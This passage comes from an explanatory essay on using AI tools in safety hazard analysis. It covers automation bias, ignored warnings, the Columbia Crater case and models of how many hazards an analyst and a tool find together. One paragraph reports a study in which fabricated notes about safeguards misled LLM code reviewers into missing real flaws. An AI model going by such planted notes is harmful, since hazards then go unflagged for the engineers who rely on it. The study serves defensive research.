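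Ziadeh and Knoche's argument implies that automation bias should be only weak among hazard analysts, who are experts doing their own work. But they note that most of the studies that found automation bias involved predictions from incomplete information, as hazard analysis generally does. They also warn that tired people may look only at what the AI has highlighted, and hazard analysis is known to be tiring.

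The research on experts mostly measures whether they follow wrong advice, which the military study lists as a limitation. Expertise should reduce these commission errors, because an engineer who knows the cut-out will recognise a false statement about it. It is less clear that expertise prevents omission errors, in which she misses a problem the tool has not flagged. In the code-review experiment, experienced developers still concentrated on the places ChatGPT had pointed out. It seems reasonable to expect safety engineers to make fewer commission errors than students, but we can be much less confident that they will make fewer omission errors.

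### What carries over to safety engineers

The student results apply most directly to junior engineers, but they conflict. With AI tools, novices did much better in reverse engineering, somewhat better in domain modelling and probably slightly worse in requirements inspection. This may be because the tools supplied more missing knowledge in some tasks than in others. An LLM can recognise a standard encryption algorithm that a novice has never seen. The students who inspected requirements already had a sheet with definitions and examples of every smell, so ChatGPT could add less.

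GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are also well behind the models engineers can use now, and a current model would probably find more than 42% of the planted issues in those short programs. Developers given the complete review usually reported every planted issue, so the finding that ChatGPT did not help them may already be out of date. The narrowing of attention may persist with better models, since even with the complete list, reviewers together commented on fewer different lines than they did unaided. This did little harm in code with planted issues because the list contained everything the researchers were counting, but an engineer given a list of hazards for a new plant can't be sure it is complete.

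The experiments are also small. Biolo and colleagues calculate that they need 60 participants to detect a medium-sized effect when each participant works both with and without the LLM. The code-review experiment had 29 participants and the requirements inspection had 34. Both experiments could easily have missed a benefit or harm large enough to matter to a company.

Finally, a participant in a code-review experiment works alone on a short program for about an hour, and nobody gets hurt if she misses something. A team carries out a HAZOP, and its members may have to defend the analysis after an accident. One of them may remember the householder, or they may all spend the morning working through the same list on the same screen. The experiments on individuals cannot show which is more likely.

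## Why correct warnings are ignored

Suppose an AI tool correctly warns that limescale can jam the relief valve on a hot-water tank, but the tank still goes on sale with no way to test the valve. The warning could have been lost at any of four points. Perhaps nobody opened the tool. Perhaps an engineer opened it but stopped reading after 40 warnings, and the limescale warning was the 41st. She may have read the warning and rejected it because the valve was new. Or she may have accepted it and it went into the HAZOP table, but nobody changed the drawing.

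Each case needs a different remedy. A clearer explanation of limescale would help only the engineer who read the flag and rejected it, while a shorter list would help the one who stopped reading at item 40. If an engineer accepted the flag but the drawing stayed the same, the tool worked and the problem is outside the tool.

### What developers did with warnings about code

Hazard analysts have had LLM tools for only about three years, but software developers have used static-analysis tools for much longer. These tools, most of which are not AI in the current sense, flag likely defects in code without running it, and the developer decides how to respond to most warnings.

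*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes three failed attempts to make a tool called FindBugs part of developers' normal work. In 2006, Google began running it every night and listing the results on a web page. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few developers looked at the page because it was outside their usual workflow. In May 2009, Google had hundreds of engineers spend a week on the warnings:

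| | Warnings | Share of all warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Produced by FindBugs | 9,473 | 100% |
| Reviewed by an engineer | 3,954 | 42% |
| Led to a bug report | 1,746 | 18% |
| Fixed | 640 | 7% |

The engineers mostly agreed with the warnings they read. Pugh (2012), who co-created FindBugs, reports that more than 81% of reviews rated the issue as one that Google must or should fix. Among the warnings that engineers read, most of the loss therefore came after they had accepted them. (Pugh also mentions more than 1,500 issues removed within several days, so 640 may understate how much code changed.)

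Leaving many of these warnings unaddressed may have been sensible. Ayewah and Pugh (2010), in *The Google FindBugs fixit*, observed that few of the issues seemed to be causing serious problems in production. When code has run for years, developers have usually already fixed its worst bugs because they noticed the trouble those bugs caused. A hazard analyst can't assume the same about a new design, which has not yet been in operation.

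Facebook had a similar failure with its analyser Infer, which it first ran every night on its whole Android codebase. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) reports that the Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the resulting issues to individual developers, who fixed almost none of them, although the team thought fewer than 20% were false alarms. When the team instead had Infer comment on each code change during code review, developers fixed over 70% of the issues. The developers explained that a report about code they weren't working on forced them to switch tasks and often had nothing to do with them.

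The comparison was not controlled, because the nightly list covered old code and the comments covered newly written code, where bugs are probably more serious on average. In a Google survey, developers considered 74% of the issues flagged while they were building their code to be real problems, compared with 21% of those flagged in code already checked in. Still, this difference is unlikely to explain a rise from almost nothing to 70%.

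If timing matters in hazard analysis, a warning about limescale in a valve is most useful on the day the engineer chooses the valve, when she can still pick another from the catalogue. A month after the order, acting on the warning means a redesign. However, an early warning may anchor her search for hazards on what the tool has flagged.

Developers can also dismiss a correct warning because of its wording. One Google check warned developers that they were passing too many values to a formatting function. About once a week, somebody reported that the check was wrong. It was right every time, but the developers didn't know that the function accepted only one kind of placeholder. The team added this fact to the message, and the complaints stopped.

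Google calls any warning on which the developer takes no useful action an "effective false positive", even if the warning is correct. Checks that comment during code review must keep their effective false positive rate below 10%. If the ratio of "Not useful" clicks to "Please fix" clicks exceeds 10%, Google also switches off the analyser until somebody improves it. This keeps developers willing to read the warnings. In hazard analysis, the same rule could switch off a correct check because engineers had misunderstood it.

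### Fifty-eight flags for nine hazards

A 10% limit would also be extremely hard to meet, because real hazards are rare among the things a tool has to consider. Suppose a HAZOP covers 500 deviations, such as MORE temperature in a particular vessel, and 10 of them are real hazards that the design does not yet address. A tool catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

- Correct flags: 90% of 10 = 9
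- False flags: 10% of 490 = 49
- Share of flags that are correct: 9 / (9 + 49) = 15.5%, or about 16%

The tool classifies 90% of the deviations correctly, yet five out of six of its flags are wrong. Catching all ten hazards would hardly change this, since 83% of its flags would still be wrong. The share of wrong flags depends mainly on how often the tool flags something harmless, as the next table shows for an engineer who needs ten minutes to check each flag.

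| Harmless deviations wrongly flagged | False flags | Correct share of flags | Time to check all flags | Time per real hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98 | 8% | 17.8 hours | 119 minutes |
| 10% | 49 | 16% | 9.7 hours | 64 minutes |
| 2% | 10 | 47% | 3.2 hours | 21 minutes |
| 0.2% | 1 | 90% | 1.7 hours | 11 minutes |

To meet Google's limit, the tool could wrongly flag only one harmless deviation out of 490. A developer might meet it by hiding the less certain flags, but the tool would then usually miss more real hazards. Facebook tolerates more false positives for security problems than for most others, and sends security issues to an on-call specialist. A company could similarly send uncertain flags about severe hazards to someone whose job is to check them.

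An engineer may rightly complain that most of the 58 flags are wrong, but that alone is a poor reason to stop reading them. About 16% of the flagged deviations are real hazards, compared with only one of the 442 unflagged deviations. Checking all 500 at ten minutes each would take 83 hours, or more than eight hours per hazard. Checking only the flagged ones takes about an hour per hazard, which is time well spent if the hazard is a tank that can explode.

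An engineer can reasonably ignore flags when she has a better use for her time. In a four-hour session she can check 24 of the 58 flags and should expect to find three or four real hazards. If she finds a new hazard every 45 minutes by searching on her own, she should search first and check the flags when her search slows down. The flags are also less useful if she would have found most of the hazards anyway. If she would have found six of the nine real hazards herself, only three of the 58 flags point to hazards she would have missed, and finding each of those takes over three hours of checking. That time is still worth spending to find an explosion hazard, but perhaps not to find a small leak.

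Engineers don't know these percentages in advance, so they have to judge the tool by the flags they have read so far. If the 58 flags are in random order, about one engineer in six will find that the first ten are all false. That engineer could easily decide that the tool is useless, although the remaining flags include nine real hazards.

### Crying wolf

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the neglect of a useful automated system "disuse". They write that false alarms commonly cause it, often because whoever set the alarm's threshold did not consider the base rate, meaning how rarely the dangerous condition occurs.

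*ATC Signaling Systems* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2020), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the "cry-wolf effect", in which operators ignore or disable an alarm they consider unreliable. One of its examples is the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. When the rig exploded in 2010, its combustible-gas alarm had been inhibited for a year so that false alarms wouldn't wake the crew at night.

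False alarms don't always make people ignore warnings. The same review cites a 2009 study of air traffic control records by Wickens and colleagues, which found no strong evidence that false collision alerts made controllers respond less often or more slowly. Controllers had often dealt with the conflict before the alert came. Ruskin and colleagues attribute this to the controllers' professionalism and constant attention to the task. Hazard analysts are professionals too, but false flags take them more time to check. A controller can look at two aircraft on a screen, while an analyst may have to find a data sheet or ring the manufacturer.

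False flags and missed hazards also affect people differently. Ruskin and colleagues describe Meyer's distinction between complying with an alarm when it sounds and relying on its silence. People who have had many false alarms tend to stop responding to alarms, while people who know that a system misses things tend to check other information. An analyst who has seen mostly false flags could therefore ignore the flags and still make omission errors, because she assumes that the unflagged parts of the design are safe.

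Engineers can also miss correct warnings because there are too many to deal with. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) reports that an engineer there could easily have hundreds of tasks in the backlog, so important signals got lost among minor ones. *Mining Fix Patterns for FindBugs Violations* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2017) warns that developers who get used to false reports may overlook severe bugs.

### Giving up on a tool after one mistake

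Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than the person using it. One team showed this in the trivia tournament run by Gor and colleagues. A question began by mentioning a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, and an AI teammate immediately answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ. The team at once asked to mute the AI, which stopped it from answering alone for the rest of the game.

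Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams in this tournament scored more points by muting AIs than they would have by leaving them active. Teams muted an AI too late in 73% of cases and too early in only 18%, but the early mutes came almost ten questions too soon, out of twenty.

In the trivia game, a muted AI still offered suggestions while the team discussed its answers. During these discussions, teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in only 3.9% of the relevant cases, whereas people in the datasets from Berger and colleagues usually stuck to their own wrong answers. But when one of a trivia team's two AIs agreed with the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

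Trivia players also learn the right answer within a minute or so, whereas a hazard analyst may never learn whether a flag was right. Her opinion of the tool therefore depends on the mistakes she can recognise, which are mostly in the parts of the design she knows best. If the tool mentions a level sensor on a tank that has none, she will notice. If it is right about water chemistry, which she knows little about, she may be unable to tell that flag from a guess. She could therefore underrate the tool in the areas where she most needs it.

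### When a correct flag deserves rejection

Some rejected flags are true but not worth acting on, such as generic entries that fit any machine. Others are specific, such as "The water can overheat if the thermostat sticks", but describe a hazard that the cut-out and the relief valve already deal with. Ruskin and colleagues give the example of a smoke detector set off by burnt toast, which people call a false alarm although there was smoke.

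However, the engineer's reason for dismissing a flag has to address the problem it identifies. If she dismisses the limescale flag because the tank has a relief valve, her argument is circular, since the flag is a warning that this valve may not open. "The valve has a test lever, and the service plan includes a yearly test" would be a good reason that a colleague could check, whereas "not credible" gives the colleague nothing to check. A company that records only "rejected" will not be able to tell later whether an engineer under-used the tool or showed good judgment.

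Claims that a safeguard exists deserve particular care if a company uses a second LLM to weed out false flags. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how well LLMs found security flaws in code when given notes from an analysis program, some of which were fabricated. False notes saying that a missing check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often. Having the model verify each note separately recovered 12 points for one model and less for another. The experiment involved no human reviewers, but an LLM filter with the same weakness would tend to delete the limescale flag if it read that the tank has a relief valve.

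### Columbia and the Crater model

The best-documented case of engineers discounting a tool's warning is the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. The tool, Crater, was an equation, not AI. Engineers developed it in 1966 for micrometeoroids and later adapted it to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Crater used the size, density and speed of a piece of debris to calculate how deep the debris would penetrate a tile.

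On 16 January 2003, a block of insulating foam struck *Columbia*'s left wing 82 seconds after launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, a Boeing engineer used Crater to predict the damage over the following weekend. He was trained on Crater but had used it only twice before, and he had reservations about using it for such a large object. *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact*, a set of Boeing slides by Parker, Chao and colleagues (2003), lists results for nine cases. In six of them, the predicted damage was deeper than the tile was thick. At one location, Crater predicted damage 4.7 inches deep in a tile less than 3 inches thick.

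The engineers discounted the prediction because Crater had overestimated damage in earlier tests, and had even predicted damage where there was none. They also expected the tile's denser and much stronger bottom layer, which Crater did not account for, to stop the foam.

Both points were true, but the first was weak evidence about this strike. The tests had used pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the board's best estimate for the foam was 1,200 cubic inches. Nobody knew whether Crater still overestimated damage for a piece 400 times larger. According to the slides themselves, the flight conditions were well outside the test data.

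A second, more important prediction concerned the reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) panels that form the front edge of the wing. The engineers used a similar equation for these, based on tests with ice. It predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at impact angles above 15 degrees, and one of their calculated trajectories hit the RCC at 21 degrees. The slides give a predicted penetration depth of 0.28 inches at 20 degrees, for panels about 0.23 inches thick. The engineers concluded that 21 degrees would be safe because foam is softer than ice, although they had no test data for foam on RCC. Some were uncomfortable with the extrapolation, but nobody did another analysis.

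*Columbia* broke up on re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. Kerr's *Impact Testing of the Orbiter Thermal Protection System* reports that NASA then fired foam at tiles and panels. Five shots at tiles on a landing-gear door did very little damage, none of it critical. A shot at an RCC panel made a hole 41 by 42.5 centimetres.

Crater's warning about the tiles was therefore probably a false alarm, and the engineers were right to doubt it, though their argument did not justify much confidence. They used similar reasoning to reject its warning about the RCC, which was correct. A tool's tendency to exaggerate is a reason to discount its warnings only in conditions where somebody has observed that tendency. An engineer who has seen an LLM overstate the dangers of ordinary water heaters cannot use that experience as a reason to discount its warnings about a new type of plant.

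The engineers knew that their analysis was uncertain and did not simply ignore the warning. NASA engineers and contractors asked three times for photographs of the wing in orbit, which could have reduced the uncertainty. Managers wanted proof of a "mandatory need", which the engineers could hardly provide without the photographs, and no one took any.

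## Two models of what an analyst and a tool find together

An analyst who uses an AI tool may discount some of its correct warnings and may search less where it flags nothing. The tool improves the analysis only if it adds more than these losses take away. Two papers from 2026 calculate the combined result with simple formulas and get opposite answers. In one, a person who finds 80% of the hazards and a tool that finds 70% together find 94%. In the other, an analyst who finds 85% alone finds only 68% after a tool has written the first draft. The papers disagree mainly about how many of the hazards missed by the tool the analyst still finds.

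### Two chances to catch each hazard

The optimistic calculation comes from Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. It is a reply to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models identify dangers in scientific laboratories. The researchers behind that test judged current models unsafe to deploy, because the models did not get past 70% at identifying hazards. Radpour objects that this treats the model as if it worked alone. If a researcher is also looking for hazards, the two of them overlook one only when both miss it:

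- Missed by the person: 20%
- Missed by the tool: 30%
- Missed by both: 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%
- Found by at least one: 94%

Designers of hot-water tanks use the same reasoning when they fit both a cut-out and a relief valve. By this calculation, even a weak tool is useful. A tool that finds 60% raises the total to 92%, and a tired person who finds only 50% reaches 85% with the 70% tool.

Multiplying the two miss rates is valid only if the misses are independent, meaning that the tool is no more likely to miss a hazard when the person has missed it. Radpour states this condition and warns that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI, but expects them to stay "largely uncorrelated" as long as the AI only advises, because an LLM does not get tired or grow used to bad practice. The paper has no measurements to support this. Fatigue is probably the weakest example for the argument, since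 tired people may look only at what the AI has highlighted, as Ziadeh and Knoche warn.

Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is good evidence that doctors can do better with AI than without it, but not that the doctors' errors and the tool's were independent. By the multiplication rule, a tool that was right 45% of the time would have achieved the same reduction (0.22 × 0.55 ≈ 0.12). If the tool was more accurate than that, either its errors overlapped with the doctors' or the doctors ignored some of its correct advice.

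Reaching 94% also requires the analyst to accept every correct flag, because 14 of those percentage points come from hazards that only the tool found. In the datasets from Berger and colleagues, people who first disagreed with a correct AI answer switched to it only about a third of the time. An analyst who accepted a third of the hazards that only the tool found would reach 85%.

### Some hazards are hard for both

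*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) links the independence assumption to an idealised setting in which neither the person nor the algorithm sees the other's output. But Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) proved in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that two methods can work entirely separately and still miss the same faults more often than the multiplication rule predicts, because some faults are harder to find than others.

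Suppose half the hazards in a design are easy for the analyst and half are hard. She finds 80% overall, and each of two tools finds 70% overall:

| | Easy for the analyst | Hard for the analyst | Analyst and tool together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 95% | 65% | |
| Tool with the same strengths | 90% | 50% | 91% |
| Tool with the opposite strengths | 50% | 90% | 97% |

The true figure can therefore be above or below 94%. Littlewood and colleagues found both patterns in an experiment on railway signalling software. Twenty-seven students checked the code of two programs and 36 tested them, looking for eight planted faults in each program. The researchers calculated that one checker and one tester would both miss 19.9% of the faults in the first program, slightly worse than the 19.4% expected under independence. In the second, the pair would both miss 17.9%, clearly better than the expected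 21.7%, because the testers were good at finding several faults that the checkers tended to miss.

People and LLMs seem to overlap in their errors more than they would if those errors were independent. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Committees of three people working without help got 62.5% right, and the LLM Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. At least one of the two was right on 78.0% of the questions, compared with the 87% expected if their errors were independent.

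Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a standard formula that allows for such overlap. If the two miss rates are p and q, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, then:

Missed by both = pq + ρ √[p(1 − p) q(1 − q)]

Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.4 between people's errors and the models'. That correlation lowers Radpour's 94% to 87%. The tool still adds seven percentage points, half the gain Radpour calculates, provided the person searches as hard as she would without it.

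### The competence shadow

Siddique doubts that she will. *The Competence Shadow* gives this name to the narrowing of an engineer's thinking by an analysis that an AI has already written. In the paper's main example, the tool finds 65% of the hazards and writes a draft, which one analyst reviews. She keeps everything correct in the draft. Working alone she would find 85% of all hazards, so without any narrowing she should also find 85% of the 35% that the tool missed. Siddique multiplies that 85% by four factors:

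| Factor | Value | What it represents | Hazards found, after this and the factors above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | The analyst searches as well as she would alone | 94.8% |
| Framing | 0.8 | The draft's categories keep 20% of the possible failures out of her mind | 88.8% |
| Attention | 0.3 | Checking the draft takes 70% of her effort | 72.1% |
| Confidence | 0.7 | She drops 30% of her own findings that are at odds with the draft | 70.0% |
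| Time | 0.6 | Management cuts the analysis from 40 hours to 24 | 68.0% |

The product of the factors is about 0.10, so the analyst keeps only a tenth of her usual ability to find what the tool missed:

Hazards found = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.68

She adds three percentage points to the tool's list and ends up 17 points below what she would have found alone.

The first row of the table is Radpour's model. With every factor at 1, Siddique's formula gives 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85 = 94.8%, the same figure as multiplying the miss rates and subtracting the product from 1 (1 − 0.15 × 0.35). When the tool drafts and one person reviews, the two papers therefore differ only in the size of the factors.

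On its own, the shorter schedule would lower the result from 94.8% to 82.9%. Its effect looks very small in the last column because it is applied last, after the other factors have already lowered the result.

Siddique calls the values illustrative and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The experiments on code review and similar tasks give some reason to believe that a draft narrows people's search, but they did not measure these factors. Siddique also argues that the conclusions hold for a wide range of values. This is true of the example, because even four mild factors of 0.9 would bring the result to 84.5%, just below the analyst alone. But that robustness depends on the tool being much weaker than the analyst.

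### How much of the search has to survive

Both calculations are special cases of an older equation. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied specialists who look for cancer in mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with software that marks suspicious features. They began with a model like Radpour's, in which the specialist and the software each have a separate chance to notice a feature. They judged it unsuitable because they could not be sure that a specialist reads an image in the same way with the software as without it. Their second model measures the specialist's performance separately for the cases where the software succeeds and those where it fails. Applied to hazards, it becomes:

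Coverage = T × a + (1 − T) × s

Here T is the share of hazards that the tool flags, a is the share of flagged hazards that enter the final analysis, and s is the share of the remaining hazards that the analyst finds herself.

| | T | a | s | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radpour's example | 70% | 100% | 80% | 94% |
| Siddique's draft review | 65% | 100% | 9% | 68% |
| The earlier example with twenty hazards | 60% | 83% | 25% | 60% |

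If the analyst accepts every correct flag, the tool improves her coverage when s is greater than (H − T)/(1 − T), where H is her coverage alone. In Siddique's example this is 0.20/0.35, or 57%. Since she would find 85% of these hazards without the tool, she can afford to lose about a third of her ability to find them. The better the tool, the more she can afford to lose:

| Share of hazards the tool flags | Share of her usual ability that an 85% analyst must keep |
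|---|---|
| 50% | 82% |
| 65% | 67% |
| 75% | 47% |
| 80% | 29% |
| 85% | 0% |

Siddique calculates the same threshold in reverse, fixing the four factors and solving for how good the tool must be. The paper gives 0.74, but its formula gives 0.84. A tool that finds 74% would lead to a final coverage of 76%, nine percentage points below the analyst alone, so 0.74 is too low. The correction strengthens Siddique's warning. With factors this severe, a tool has to be almost as good as the analyst before reviewing its draft is worthwhile.

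Shi and colleagues come closest to measuring how much of their own ability people keep when they use a tool. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, committees were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time with three candidate answers from Sonnet. Google's Gemini gave a different kind of help, splitting each question into smaller tasks, and on the questions it got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People therefore kept 56% to 60% of their ability to be right where the model was wrong. In Siddique's example, that would give coverage of 82% or 83%, slightly worse than the analyst alone and far better than 68%.

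This is only a rough guide to hazard analysis, because the participants were online workers who usually saw a wrong answer where a hazard analyst would see no flag. Shi and colleagues also caution that their comparison between assisted and unassisted answers is observational, so the assistance may not have caused the whole difference. Their closest data to a missed hazard are the judgments of unsafe plans. Committees judged 89.7% of these plans correctly alone, and 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help.

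The code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues cannot narrow the range much. On the figures given earlier, the developers found roughly 14% of the planted issues that ChatGPT had missed. They kept 28% of their ability if they would have found half of those issues unaided, and all of it if they would have found only 14%.

### Siddique's four working structures

Siddique applies the same assumptions to four ways of dividing the work. In the formulas, k is the number of people and r is the product of the four factors.

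| Structure | How it works | Formula for coverage | Siddique's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial Dependency | The tool writes a draft and people review it | T + (1 − T)[1 − (1 − rH)^k] | 68% |
| Independent Analysis | People and tool work separately, then pool their lists | 1 − ρb − (1 − ρ)(1 − H)^k (1 − T) | 88% |
| Tool Augmentation | People find the hazards, and the tool does supporting tasks | H(1 − εδ) | 84% |
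| Human-Initiated Exploration | People finish their own analysis, then the tool suggests additions | H + (1 − H) × a × (1 − v) × T | 90% |

The paper's main argument for independent work is the gap between 68% and 88%, but the 68% is for one analyst and the 88% is for three. By Siddique's formula, three people reviewing the tool's draft would reach 73%. More importantly, three independent analysts would reach 87.8% without any tool. Adding the tool raises this by about 0.1 percentage points, so almost all of the apparent benefit over a lone analyst comes from the two additional people.

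For one analyst and the tool, the formula for independent work gives 84.3%. This is impossible, because the analyst finds 85% alone and the pooled list includes everything she finds. The error comes from the term ρb, which represents blind spots that everybody shares. Siddique sets ρ to 0.3 and b to 0.4, so nobody can find 12% of the hazards. But the analyst's 85% already excludes the hazards she cannot see, so the formula subtracts the shared blind spots twice. For one analyst with no tool, it gives 77.5% instead of 85%.

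The idea of a shared blind spot is still sound. Ghanem and Al-Bander show, for AI systems that audit one another, that adding auditors with the same blind spot cannot reduce the missed faults below the size of that blind spot. The formula can be corrected by assuming that the 85% of hazards the analyst finds and the 65% the tool finds all fall within the 88% outside the shared blind spot. Together they then find 87%, two percentage points more than the analyst alone.

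The formula for Human-Initiated Exploration does not have this flaw. The analyst first finds her 85%. The tool could find 65% of the rest, but Siddique reduces this by 30% because the tool may copy her way of dividing up the system (v), and assumes that she accepts 70% of its valid additions (a). The result is 89.8%. If the tool did not copy her and she accepted every valid addition, the result would be 94.8%, which matches Radpour's figure.

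That does not make it better than independent work, although the printed results suggest it does. The 90% leaves out time pressure and the shared blind spot, which would cap it at 88%. Siddique suggests a factor of 0.85 for the milder pressure in independent work, although that calculation omits it too. If the analyst had 15% less time for her first pass and found 15% fewer hazards, Human-Initiated Exploration would drop from 90% to 81%, below what she finds with her normal hours.

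Tool Augmentation can never do better than the analyst alone, because the tool only handles supporting work such as documentation and does not look for hazards. The small loss, from 85% to 84%, comes from tasks that someone wrongly treated as routine. Siddique sets the chance of such an error (ε) at 3% and assumes it affects half the hazards (δ). In the model, this arrangement saves 30% of the time on supporting work, but the analyst uses none of the saved time to search for hazards. If she did, the result could well be above 85%.

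After these corrections, reviewing the tool's draft still ranks last if the four factors are close to Siddique's values. The formulas are not a good basis for ranking the other three approaches.

### What both models leave out

**False flags.** A tool that flagged every conceivable deviation would achieve 100% coverage by either formula. Radpour calls a false positive "operational friction", which is fair for a single flag, but reading many false flags takes time away from the search. Siddique's attention factor therefore depends on the tool as well as the analyst. In the earlier HAZOP example, a tool that wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless deviations produced 9.7 hours of checking, or 40% of a 24-hour analysis. At a rate of 20%, checking would take 74% of the time, close to the 70% that Siddique assumes. At 2%, it would take 13%.

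Both models ignore severity, counting a burst tank and a dripping tap as one hazard each. To handle the same problem in software, Littlewood and colleagues weighted each fault by how often it makes the program fail. Hazards could be weighted by their share of the expected harm. Suppose a tank has ten hazards, and the burst accounts for 60% of the expected harm while the other nine share the rest equally. A tool that finds those nine covers 90% of the hazards but only 40% of the harm. An analyst who finds the burst and four others covers 50% of the hazards and 78% of the harm.

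Averages can also mislead a company about which improvements to a tool are worth paying for. Strigini and colleagues give an example with invented but realistic numbers, in which 90% of cancers are easy to detect and specialists using the software miss 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the software's misses on the easy cases to a tenth of their original number lowers the specialists' overall miss rate only to 18.7%, because they do almost as well on those cases when the software fails. The same improvement on the difficult 10% lowers the rate to 17.1%.

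**Diminishing returns.** Siddique's attention and time factors leave the analyst about seven of her original 40 hours, or 18%, for her own search. The model assumes that she then finds 18% as much as she would in the full 40 hours. In practice, people usually find the obvious hazards first. If every hazard she has not yet found is equally likely to turn up in the next hour, she would find 29% of the hazards in seven hours, rather than the 15% Siddique calculates. This would raise the final coverage from 68% to 71%. The correction could be smaller, because the hazards that the tool missed may take longest to find.

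In Siddique's model, the analyst verifies the draft perfectly. A real analyst may count the same evidence twice, taking the tool's agreement as independent confirmation when both relied on the same textbook. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models people who make this mistake when they classify something, a task similar to deciding whether a flag is valid. A weak AI makes them less accurate than they would be alone, because the little information it adds does not make up for the double counting. A very capable AI is more accurate without them. Between these extremes is a range of AI capability where the person and the AI do best together, and this range narrows as their information overlaps more.

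### Measurements that would decide between them

Among hazards the tool misses, the most useful comparison is between the share that analysts find with the tool and the share that similar analysts find without it. If both shares are 85%, Radpour is right that the tool leaves the analysts' search intact. If the shares are 9% with the tool and 85% without it, Siddique's illustrative factors are about right.

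As in the trial with withheld flags, people with and without the tool have to look for the same hazards. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, used data of this kind from a study in which 50 professionals interpreted 180 mammograms both with and without computer support. They estimated how the support changed the probability of a right or wrong decision, because common methods of assessment can miss cases where a computer aid makes decisions worse.

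A trial with hazard analysts should also record how many of the tool's correct flags they accept, because both models assume that they accept all of them in the cases compared here. The unaided group's lists would show how much the analysts' misses overlap with the tool's, and so what the two could find working separately. Both groups need the same number of hours, so that a shorter schedule cannot explain a loss.

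Researchers can learn whether a tool helps without measuring Siddique's four factors separately, since only their product affects the result. The separate values matter when a company wants to fix the problem. Time logs could show how much of the work was checking, and the analysts' rough notes could show which findings they dropped.

A fairly small trial could tell the two models apart. Suppose researchers plant 20 hazards in a design and the tool flags 13 of them. Analysts who find 85% of hazards without the tool should find about six of the seven it misses. If they still find six when using the tool, Radpour's model fits. Siddique's factors predict that they will find fewer than one on average. If they accept all 13 correct flags, they need to find four of the other seven to match the 17 they would find alone.

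## Changing the order of work between analyst and tool

An analyst who starts from a tool's draft may not look for hazards beyond those it lists. If she finishes her own list before opening the tool, the draft cannot limit her search. A company can make this change with the tool it already has, so it is one of the cheaper remedies to try.

### Four ways to analyse the tank

Many of the tools described so far write a draft for the analyst to review. She gives the tool a description of the household hot-water tank and gets back a table of, say, fifteen flags. She checks each one against the drawings and data sheets, deletes the wrong ones and adds whatever she thinks is missing. This arrangement needs only one person, and the tool produces a complete-looking table within minutes. But it makes her more likely to accept a wrong flag unchecked or to stop searching after the last flag, as described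 earlier.

She can also work first, from the same description, and save her list before switching the tool on. The tool then uses the description and her list to suggest hazards she missed. This takes as long as a full unaided analysis, plus the time to check the additions. It fails if she dismisses the limescale flag because she has already dealt with the relief valve and thinks the analysis is finished. The tool may also copy her way of dividing up the tank, so that a list organised by component gets more component failures but still leaves out the householder. The company can avoid this by running the tool on the description alone and comparing the two lists afterwards.

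In a third arrangement, the analyst and the tool work separately, and a second engineer merges their lists, combining the entries that match and checking those that appear on only one list. The company pays for the second engineer's time. The arrangement fails if the description leaves out the householder, since the householder will then probably be missing from both lists, or if the second engineer deletes a correct entry because it looks odd.

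Finally, the company can use the tool only for formatting and cross-references. The tool receives the finished table, numbers the rows, links each hazard to its safeguard and flags inconsistencies, such as a relief valve that opens at 90°C in one row and 95°C in another. It suggests no hazards, so it can't narrow the analyst's search for them. But it can still remove a hazard from the table if it treats "valve leaks" and "valve jams shut" as duplicates and keeps only the harmless one.

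In the invented design with twenty hazards, the analyst finds 13 alone. The tool flags 12 of the hazards, including four that she missed, and adds three false flags. Suppose each entry takes ten minutes to check.

| Order of work | Entries to check | Checking time | Hazards in the final analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool drafts, analyst reviews | 15 | 2.5 hours | 12 |
| Analyst works first, then checks the tool's additions | 7 | 1.2 hours | 13 to 17 |
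| Separate lists, third person reconciles | 12 | 2 hours | up to 17 |
| Tool only formats | 0 | none | 13 |

The 12 in the top row comes from the earlier assumption that the analyst searches much less after seeing a draft. The times do not include her own search, which is shortest when the tool writes the draft.

Starting from a draft saves time on work that is mostly transcription. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 clinical research coordinators copied details from trial protocols into a spreadsheet. Their median time was 40% lower when they corrected a spreadsheet already filled in by AI. But the protocols contained everything they needed, whereas the hazards of a new tank are not written down anywhere.

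### Independent judgments with a tie-breaker

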